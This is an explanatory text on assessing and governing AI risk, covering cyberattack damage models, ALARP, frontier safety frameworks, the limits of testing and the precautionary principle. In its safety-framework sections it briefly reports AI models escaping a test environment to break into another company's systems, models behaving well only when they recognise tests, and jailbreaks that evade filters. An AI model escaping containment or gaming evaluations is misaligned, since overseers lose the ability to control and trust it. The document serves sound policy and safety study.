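An attacker usually has to break in, gain control of other machines and avoid failing in several other ways, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If an attack has five necessary steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack succeeds about 8% of the time. A defender can stop the whole attack by making one step nearly impossible.

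### What the cyberattack models found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine types of attack, from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. They first estimated the annual damage if attackers had no useful help from AI. They then estimated how each factor in that estimate would change if attackers had unrestricted access to models that could solve increasingly difficult hacking problems. These problems came from two standard tests: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws.

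Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, in which criminals break into small businesses, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this scenario alone, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers used Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts. A human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

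In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of October 2025 increased the expected damage. If AI could solve every problem in both tests, the damage would be considerably higher. Depending on the scenario, the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers or from it making each attack more successful or more costly.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, spying by states and ransom attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the apparent fall came from the way the model expressed its uncertainty. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some of the rare, very expensive attacks and so lowered the average.

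The researchers could compare human and simulated experts on the ransom scenario. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, in some cases by 70%. Multiplying two factors that are each 70% too low gives a result about 11 times too low. The human experts estimated much larger increases in total damage, in places more than ten times larger. The researchers acknowledge that the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

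The human experts were not always reliable either. One gave an estimate three times lower than the figure for attacks without AI, which they seemed to have overlooked. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. The experts disagreed most about quantities, and that disagreement grew as the hacking problems got harder. AI models have improved a great deal since October 2025, so the estimates for highly capable AI are now more relevant, but they are also the least certain.

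Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could say which factor they think is wrong. Two people who both call a risk "significant" may not notice that they disagree about the number of attackers until one estimates 250 and the other 2,500.

### How uncertain inputs widen the answer

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that each of the four factors in the earlier example is between half and twice its estimate. The expected annual damage was $32.4 million, but it would be about $2 million if every factor were half its estimate and about $518 million if every factor were twice its estimate.

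Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. Murray and colleagues account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each factor from its plausible range, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. In the example, each of the four inputs could be wrong by a factor of two. If errors in either direction are equally likely, about 90% of the results would fall between $8 million and $130 million, so the answer could be wrong by a factor of four.

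However, the errors may not be independent. An expert who is too pessimistic about the number of attackers may also be too pessimistic about the damage. At worst, the 90% range would stretch from $2 million to $518 million. In the cyberattack study, the researchers dealt with this by taking all the values for each simulated result from the same expert, so that any consistent pessimism or optimism carried through to the result.

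The width of the range matters when somebody compares the estimate with a limit. American aviation rules require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Murray and colleagues would like regulators to be able to set similarly concrete limits for AI.

In the example with independent errors, the middle estimate is $32.4 million a year. The average of the simulated results is higher, at about $46 million, because a few very large losses pull it up. Both would be below a regulatory limit of $50 million a year, but there would still be about a 30% chance that the true figure was above it. The regulator would have to say in advance how sure a developer must be of staying below the limit, or each developer could choose the figure that suited it.

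Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to present estimates of likelihood and severity for frontier models. They worry that people will settle too early on a simplified score, when a single risk may involve many interacting scenarios. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing the range and the main scenarios with the central estimate, and saying which assumption would change the result most.

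Some risks don't yet have enough evidence for a useful number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applied the same method to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to set a numerical minimum for a threshold. Loss of human control over AI is even harder to quantify because there is no historical record. An assessor can still set out the steps to harm and mark the ones that nobody can estimate, so that researchers can see which tests or studies are missing.

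## Choosing safeguards and deciding whether to release

Once the city knows which risks matter most, it has to choose safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to use the tool. A company with a new frontier model makes the same two decisions, usually with much less evidence about what could go wrong.

### The order of safeguards

Safety engineers usually try first to remove a hazard, then to reduce the risk through design, then to add protective measures, and finally to warn and train users. The AI Act lists a provider's duties in much the same order.

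| Step | Benefits tool | Frontier model that knows biology |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Stop using the tool | Leave dangerous material out of the training data |
| Reduce the risk by design | Keep paying applicants during a check | Train the model to refuse dangerous requests |
| Add protective measures | Have a second official check each flag before payment stops | Filter dangerous answers and check who the user is |
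| Inform users | Teach officials how often the tool is wrong | Publish rules of use and known weaknesses |

The earlier steps depend less on people. If the city keeps paying applicants during a check, a busy official can't delay a payment by mistake. But a second check works only if the second official examines the file, and training works only if officials remember it and have time to act on it.

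The order concerns which safeguards to rely on, so the city can introduce them in a different sequence. It could warn officials today about applicants with irregular earnings while the software company spends months correcting the tool. The danger is that the city then treats the warning as the solution.

Frontier developers rely heavily on safeguards because knowledge that helps an immunology student may also help someone make a weapon. Anthropic (2026) describes plans for four layers: limits on who can use the model with relaxed safeguards; classifiers, which are smaller AI models that screen prompts and answers as they appear; slower, more detailed monitoring for threats; and a response team that patches the system when someone finds a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards.

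Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If three filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, and their misses are independent, only one such request in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three miss the same requests, for example because the same disguise works on each filter, one in ten gets through.

### How low is low enough?

Some risk nearly always remains after safeguards are in place. The AI Act requires this residual risk to be acceptable but sets no numerical threshold. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* uses a test from safety engineering to decide what is acceptable, under which an organisation must make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

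ALARP divides risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are intolerable whatever the benefits, and Teichmann puts the uses the Act bans there. Risks in the bottom band are so small that nobody needs to do more about them. Teichmann places high-risk systems in the middle band, where the provider must keep reducing the risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. If the best available safeguards still leave an unacceptable risk, the provider should not release the system.

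In 1949, after a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner, an English court held that an employer could skip a precaution only if its cost was grossly out of proportion to the risk. This test is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, which would let the employer skip a precaution that cost slightly more than the harm it prevented.

Suppose a second official could check every flag before the city stops a payment. This would cost €90,000 a year and prevent 600 of the 1,200 wrong flags, so each one prevented would cost €150. If a quarter of the applicants who wait three weeks lose €400 each in late fees and interest, and the others lose nothing, the average loss is €100.

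The second check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because the city would spend €150 to spare an applicant €100 of harm. Under ALARP the city should probably pay for it, since few people would call a cost of 1.5 times the harm grossly disproportionate. If the check prevented only 60 wrong flags, each would cost €1,500 to prevent, and the city could reasonably refuse. Someone has to decide where between those two figures the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. The €100 also leaves out distress and the rare case in which a family loses its home.

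An average of €150 can hide very different results for different applicants. Checking all 2,000 flags costs €45 per flag. Suppose that 880 of them, including 720 of the wrong ones, fall on people with irregular earnings, and that the second official catches half of the wrong flags in every group:

| Flags checked | Cost | Wrong flags prevented | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with irregular earnings (880) | €39,600 | 360 | €110 |
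| All other applicants (1,120) | €50,400 | 240 | €210 |
| Everyone (2,000) | €90,000 | 600 | €150 |

The city might decide to check only the first group, or to check everyone because a cost of twice the harm is not grossly disproportionate. Either way, it should judge the €210 separately rather than average it with the cheaper checks to get €150.

It should also compare the second check with safeguards that come earlier in the order. Suppose a benefit is worth €200 a week and the city keeps paying it during checks. Over three weeks, the city would pay €480,000 to the 800 applicants whose files have real problems. If it owed them none of this and later recovered 90%, it would lose €48,000. All 1,200 wrongly flagged applicants would get their money on time, at a cost of €40 each. This protects twice as many people as the second check for about half the money. An assessor who looked only at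 the second check might have judged it reasonable and missed the better option.

The second check might still be worth having because it could also catch officials' mistakes. In the earlier example, 120 people lost the benefit altogether because overworked officials wrongly confirmed the flags against them. If a second official caught half of these mistakes, the check would cost €1,500 for each person it helped. Someone who goes without €200 a week for six months loses €5,200, so the check would pass even an ordinary cost-benefit test.

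ALARP is an interpretation of the AI Act, which requires providers to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible". That standard could be stricter than ALARP, because a feasible measure may be very expensive. ALARP also suits the risk of delays better than the risk of discrimination. The city can't necessarily defend an error rate of 18% for one group by showing that a lower rate would cost too much, since discrimination law may forbid the difference between groups. Teichmann accepts that deciding how much bias is acceptable takes political and ethical judgement as well as technical analysis.

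### How frontier developers decide

The city can count wrong flags. A frontier developer can't count catastrophes, so it starts from what its model is able to do. The procedure usually has four steps:

1. The developer sets a capability threshold, such as being able to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.
2. It tests the model to find out whether it has reached the threshold.
3. If it has, or if the tests can't rule this out, the developer applies stronger safeguards.
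4. Staff write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and somebody with authority accepts or rejects it.

Engineers call a detailed version of this argument a safety case, and aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI wants structured safety documents before any frontier training run continues, if the run uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve.

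For instance, a developer might claim that releasing its model will not make a biological attack by amateurs significantly more likely. The simplest way to support this claim is to show that the model can't help them. If it can, the developer has to show that its filters block this help, that amateurs can't easily get round the filters, and that they can't steal an unfiltered copy of the model. An outsider can then ask which of these claims has the weakest evidence.

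Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. The first applies if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The second applies if a model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out disastrous sabotage. The fourth applies if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

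For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most at the fourth threshold, where it thinks the industry should be able to make a strong case that even groups backed by the most capable states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans detailed logging, tests of its own safeguards and security research, but it does not guarantee that these will achieve that level of safety.

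OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

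Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In the breach, models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing, which shows that safeguards for frontier models can use enough computing to tempt a company to cut them.

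The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework call their thresholds "critical capability levels". When a model reaches a misuse threshold, a company body must approve a safety case before general release.

Developers covered by the EU's code of practice must write their own framework that defines risk tiers by measurable capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what current models can do. As Zhang and colleagues explain, developers also estimate when they will pass the highest tier, which gives authorities time to prepare. In between, they run lighter tests at "trigger points", such as a certain amount of training compute. The code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's binding duties.

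| Framework | What calls for stronger safeguards | Who accepts the remaining risk | If competitors are less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four thresholds, covering weapons, sabotage and automated research | Chief executive and a senior safety officer | May go ahead partly for this reason, if the board and trustees approve |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in one of three areas | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | May relax its requirements, but must announce it |
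| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Critical capability levels | A company governance body | May not adopt every safeguard |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Tiers that each developer defines | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | The legal duty to reduce risk still applies |

All three companies leave themselves some room to respond to competitors, and each decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, which may take considerable judgement. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

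### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

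Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also found fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, because it could not say far in advance which tests or protections a new model would need.

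Suppose a careful developer adds one percentage point a year to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless rival adds three, for a total of four. If the careful developer pauses and its customers and researchers move to the rival, the rival might add 4.5 points, and the pause would have increased the total risk. If the rival added only 3.5, the pause would have reduced it. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how competitors would respond to a pause, which is hard to know in advance. The company says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

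Each developer can justify continuing by pointing to the others, so they might all continue even if each would rather stop. A firm promise to pause could help because competitors and governments could rely on it. It could also help a company resist commercial pressure, which is likely to be strongest when a pause is most needed.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases, both involving models that cross its fourth threshold. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet do the same. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either case applies.

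Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so now that it has withdrawn the promise. On 30 November 2026 it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to improve safeguards, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

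### What tests before release cannot show

If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests of a model and sees no dangerous failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. If each test has a probability *p* of failure, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would therefore pass all 3,000 tests about 5% of the time.

If a model goes through 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper 95% bound on its failure rate is about 0.1%. A quick way to estimate this bound is to divide three by the number of tests. If people used the model 10 million times, a rate of 0.1% would mean 10,000 failures. The actual rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

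This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 3,000 tests were 150 requests, each worded 20 ways, and the wording made no difference to the results, the developer would have only 150 independent results. The bound would then be 2%, or 200,000 failures in 10 million uses.

Attackers increase the risk because they deliberately look for failures. With a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Anyone who succeeds can then tell others how they did it.

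Testers may also fail to draw out what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and using the best one. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

A model might also behave well only because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues reported that this is happening more often. If a model recognised 2,700 of the 3,000 tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 300 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the bound would rise to 1%. If it recognised every test, the results would provide no evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one. Anthropic's policy lists models' growing ability to detect and manipulate tests as a reason the company can't guarantee it will keep meeting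 its own standard on sabotage.

### Guarantees and proportionate testing

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) concludes that regulators should not rely on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, to decide whether a model is safe. It compares AI with cars. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h should also protect them at lower speeds, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody understands language models well enough to infer from a safe response to one prompt that the response to another will be safe.

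The study used 160 dangerous requests from the AIR-Bench benchmark, ten in each of 16 categories. It presented each one to 11 models in 20 ways, changing details such as capitalization and punctuation but not the request itself. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. For most models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points depending on the presentation, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20. One model gave suicide methods in response to one version of a request but refused another version.

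The experiment is good evidence against trusting a benchmark that presents each request in only one way, but weaker evidence against testing in general, because the researchers found the problem by testing. A developer could test many versions of each request and report the worst score as well as the average. The models were also fairly small, and none was among the most capable of 2026. Some of the variation may come from mistakes by the model that judged the answers.

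Stanovsky and colleagues propose two tiers of regulation instead of benchmarks. In high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, a human expert would have to stay involved, and auditors would examine the system's real outputs. Users of lower-risk tools would get clear warnings. The researchers recognise that experts may simply approve whatever the AI suggests, and call for research into preventing this. The high-risk tier depends on that research succeeding, as the city's officials show. Human review is also impractical for an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour.

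*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), an article in *Science*, calls for scientific methods to make the AI Act's evaluations of systemic risk proportionate in practice. EU law requires regulators to act in proportion to their aims, so these evaluations should provide meaningful information without burdening developers excessively.

The arithmetic of testing suggests one way to do it. Suppose each test costs €10:

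| Tests without a failure | Cost | Upper 95% bound | Possible failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | €3,000 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | €30,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | €300,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

Three hundred tests may be enough for a program that drafts advertisements, where a failure means an embarrassing slogan. Even 30,000 may be too few for a program that advises on drug doses, and its developer would do better to add a safeguard such as a pharmacist's check than to pay for another 270,000 tests.

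The two positions are compatible if regulators don't expect tests to guarantee safety. Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, compare safeguards and estimate an upper limit for some failure rates. These are good reasons to require more testing when the possible harm is greater. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, passing the tests isn't enough to justify release. The developer also needs safeguards that would still work if the tests had missed something.

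### Who should be able to refuse release

A written argument for releasing a model can prevent harm only if somebody can reject it. In most companies, the people who know a model best also gain from releasing it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees that elects some of the directors. The decision needs the approval of the board and trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway.

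Outside experts have less power. Anthropic must obtain an external review if the trust asks for one, or if a model crosses the company's fourth threshold and the company has removed important details from the public risk report. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, as the evaluation group METR has done, but they can't stop a release, and their comments may arrive after it.

The EU's code of practice divides responsibility for risk inside a company into four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the work is adequate (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). A product manager might own a risk while an internal auditor checks the safeguards. This can make it harder for one person to set the test, pass it and approve the release, but everyone still works for the same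 company.

American policy also relies on companies. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

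Some developers now want governments to do more. Anthropic's policy suggests that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would require audits, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for public institutions that can evaluate models before release, although being able to test a model does not by itself give an institution the power to block its release.

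For the most capable models, an outside authority should have the power to block a release. Their developers could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, they have strong reasons to keep up with competitors, and the people at risk have no say in the decision. The developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate, since it holds most of the evidence. The authority would need staff who can examine the model directly. It would also need a deadline for giving its reasons, so that it can't block a release just by doing nothing.

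Developers do not need the EU's permission to release a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can ask them to restrict or withdraw one, and can fine them if they refuse. These powers are useful while the developer runs the model on its own computers, but much less so once it has published the model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall all the copies. Requiring permission in advance therefore matters most for powerful models that a developer plans to publish.

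Requiring a national authority to approve every benefits tool would be excessive. The city can refuse to use the tool, and could give that decision to somebody outside the department that hopes to save money with it. This person should see the error rates for each group before the city signs the contract and be able to suspend the tool later. To make suspension practical, the city would also need to keep enough trained officials to handle applications by hand.

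## Deciding when the evidence is incomplete: the precautionary principle

The city could count its wrong flags, so it could work out whether a second check was worth the money. It can't do the same for the software company's update, which reads applicants' letters and hasn't been tested. The update might treat clumsy English as a sign of fraud, in which case people who write English badly could wait weeks for their money, and some might lose their homes. But the letters might instead help the tool recognise honest applicants, and then refusing the update would leave some of the 1,200 wrong flags in place.

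The best-known guide to making decisions when the evidence is incomplete is the precautionary principle, which grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kaivanto (2025) notes that the principle has more than 20 definitions and picks out three, each stricter than the last.

### Three versions

The usual weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The principle does not specify who has to prove what.

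The strong version comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and environmental activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. According to *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), a statement from SEHN, the network that convened the meeting, people should take precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. The participants did not mention cost, but they wanted decision-makers to examine all the alternatives, including taking no action.

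An even stricter version requires proof of safety. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee that governments should prevent a risky activity "until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Kaivanto points out that this literally requires certainty, which is a higher standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires.

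| | Weak (Rio) | Strong (Wingspread) | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Threat of serious or irreversible damage | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Risk of significant damage, with its nature or likelihood uncertain |
| Response | Do not postpone measures for lack of certainty | Take precautions | Prevent the activity |
| Burden of proof | Not stated | On the proponent | On the proponent, who must show that no damage will occur |
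| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Under the weak version, the city could not dismiss the worry about clumsy English just because it was unproven. If a test on old letters was cheap, the city should run it. Under the strong version, the software company would have to run the test and show the city the results. The company could never satisfy the strictest version, because even 3,000 letters without a failure would leave a possible failure rate of about 0.1%.

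These versions mix the choice of how much doubt should trigger a response with the choice of what the response should be. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) clarifies the second choice with a list by the law professor Richard Stewart. Governments might simply refuse to let uncertainty block regulation, add a margin of safety, require the best available technology, or ban the activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. For a frontier model, a margin of safety might mean adding safeguards while the model is still somewhat below a capability threshold.

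### The European Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out a procedure for applying the principle. Officials first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as completely as they can. They may use the principle if there are reasonable grounds for concern but the evidence is too limited or inconclusive to determine the risk. They should take account of minority views held by credible scientists.

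Any measure they then take has to meet six conditions. The Commission was writing about the environment and the health of people, animals and plants, but the conditions also make sense for the city's update:

| Condition | What the city might do |
|---|---|
| Proportional to the chosen level of protection | Try the update in one district instead of banning it |
| Non-discriminatory | Put the same limits on a rival company's letter-reading tool |
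| Consistent with similar measures | Ask for about as much testing as it did for the check on earnings |
| Based on the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting | Count the delays the update might prevent as well as those it might cause |
| Subject to review | Reconsider when test results arrive |
| Able to assign responsibility for producing evidence | Require the software company to test the update on old letters |

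A ban may be disproportionate, but the Commission accepted that it is sometimes the only possible response. Officials can also fund research, warn the public, set provisional limits or decide to do nothing. The Commission called choosing an acceptable level of risk a political responsibility, so officials can't leave that choice to scientists.

Review of a "provisional" measure depends on new knowledge rather than a set date, so the measure could last for decades if nobody did the research. A company whose product is off the market has more reason to do that research than a regulator with other priorities, which is a practical argument for making the company produce the evidence.

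However, the Commission would not shift the burden of proof everywhere. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers have to show that a product is dangerous in most cases, but medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. For other products, officials may decide case by case to make a company prove that there is no danger. The Commission's position is therefore closer to Rio than to Wingspread, but the licensing scheme that Malgieri and Pasquale propose would treat high-risk AI more like a medicine.

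### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle. He considers it close to a truism but still useful, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 survey opposed any costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation of any scientifically plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that this version "leads in no direction at all" because regulation creates risks too.

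Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs but also keeps effective ones from patients who need them. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and some substitutes for asbestos also cause cancer. In 2001, American officials were considering a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives. That is at least $1.8 million for each life saved, and possibly $40 million. The head of the environmental agency also worried that the cost would force some local water systems to close, leading people to dig private wells with even more arsenic.

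The city faces the same difficulty. Using the update might delay payments to people who write English badly, while refusing it might delay payments to people whose letters would have cleared them. If the city must avoid every plausible risk of delay, it can neither use the update nor refuse it.

Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They feel losses more strongly than missed gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. A newspaper might report that a new AI tool had wrongly delayed a payment, but it would be less likely to report a delay caused by the city's refusal to buy a better tool.

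Sachs replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that the strong version does not require anyone to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs, and that its main purpose is to make companies research the dangers of their products before harm occurs. The Wingspread text partly supports this reading, since the participants wanted decision-makers to consider alternatives. But shifting the burden of proof settles only who must produce the evidence. The city still has to decide how much evidence is enough and whether to count the delays caused by waiting for it.

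Some defenders of the precautionary principle would ignore any risk whose evidence falls below a fixed threshold. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, explains that this doesn't solve the problem, because the evidence that a precaution would cause harm may also pass the threshold. Steel also rejects the suggestion that people should consider only the danger they set out to prevent. Giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, but anyone deciding when doctors should do this also has to consider resistant bacteria.

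The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Steel discusses, limits the principle to cases in which it gives clear advice. Gardiner uses the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only if four conditions hold:

- nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the possible outcomes
- the precaution is sure to avoid catastrophe
- it costs very little
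- every alternative could lead to catastrophe

Without such limits, maximin can lead to strange choices. Suppose a company would gain €100 million by releasing a model if it is harmless, lose €10 million if it is harmful, and gain nothing by holding it back. Under maximin, the company should hold the model back, since the worst outcome is then zero. Under minimax regret, it should release the model, because it could miss out on €100 million by holding it back but could lose only €10 million by releasing it. Different writers have proposed each of these rules as a basis for the precautionary principle, although they can conflict.

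Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, so the case does not show what to do when the precaution requires a large sacrifice or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also rejects Gardiner's approach, and denies that precautionary principles can usefully be ranked from weak to strong. Few decisions about frontier AI meet all four conditions. For example, if one company pauses, a competitor may release a similar model, so the pause might not prevent any harm.

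Steel thinks the answer is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should correspond to the risk. Other writers had already suggested this, but Steel finds their versions too vague. Pointing out that governments have milder options than a ban isn't enough, because these can also do enough harm to trigger the principle.

The city could apply this by judging each precaution by the same standard as the danger. Refusing the update for a year might leave hundreds of people waiting for money, so the principle would count against the refusal as well as the update. Testing the update on old letters for two weeks would harm almost nobody, so the principle would support the test without also forbidding it. This answers Sunstein's objection when a mild precaution is available. It helps much less when every option could do serious harm, and somebody then has to compare the harms.

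### The innovation principle

Some opponents of precaution start from the opposite presumption. Kaivanto quotes the American writer Adam Thierer, who argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and that problems can be dealt with later if they arise. In a 2019 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin applied this approach to AI, urging governments to replace the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle" so that speculative fears would not hold back concrete benefits.

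A milder innovation principle comes from European industry. Since 2013, a group of companies has asked EU institutions to assess and address how every proposed rule would affect innovation. The Commission adopted a version of this principle for its own proposals, including those on AI, though EU law has no agreed definition of it.

Kaivanto cites several critics, including legal scholars and a researcher at a European trade union institute, who suspect that the innovation principle is a way for corporate lobbyists to weaken precaution. In Kaivanto's view, industry's proposed wording can mean simply that governments should count the benefits they lose by blocking a product. But its demand to "address" every effect on innovation could also mean preventing all of them, however dangerous the product.

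Castro and McLaughlin's version has much the same weakness as a demand for proof of safety, because it requires very strong evidence from one side and hardly any from the other. It also assumes that people can fix problems later, which the Collingridge dilemma gives reason to doubt. A presumption in favour of release makes more sense for a program that suggests recipes, which its maker can correct overnight, than for a powerful model that anyone can download and keep.

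### Weighing two kinds of mistake

Kaivanto argues that the milder versions of the two principles are compatible, because both require governments to weigh the consequences of two possible mistakes. A government can block a system that would have been safe, which is a type I error in his model, or allow one that turns out to be harmful, a type II error. The model comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics about telling a real signal from noise.

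Suppose a regulator has to decide on 1,000 AI systems, of which 10% are harmful. Blocking a harmless one costs society €1 million in lost benefits. Allowing a harmful one costs €90 million more than blocking it would. The regulator first compares the expected costs of the two mistakes:

ratio = (chance of no harm × cost of a mistaken stop) ÷ (chance of harm × cost of a mistaken go-ahead)

Here that is (0.9 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 90), or 0.1.

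The regulator also has a test that gives each system a danger score. Harmless systems score 0 on average and harmful ones score higher, but scores vary within each group, so the two groups overlap. The test's discriminability, *d′*, is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations. If *d′* is 1, a randomly chosen harmful system outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 76% of the time. If *d′* is 0, this happens half the time, and the test is useless.

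If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the regulator minimises the expected cost by stopping every system that scores above this cut-off:

cut-off = ln(ratio) ÷ *d′* + *d′* ÷ 2

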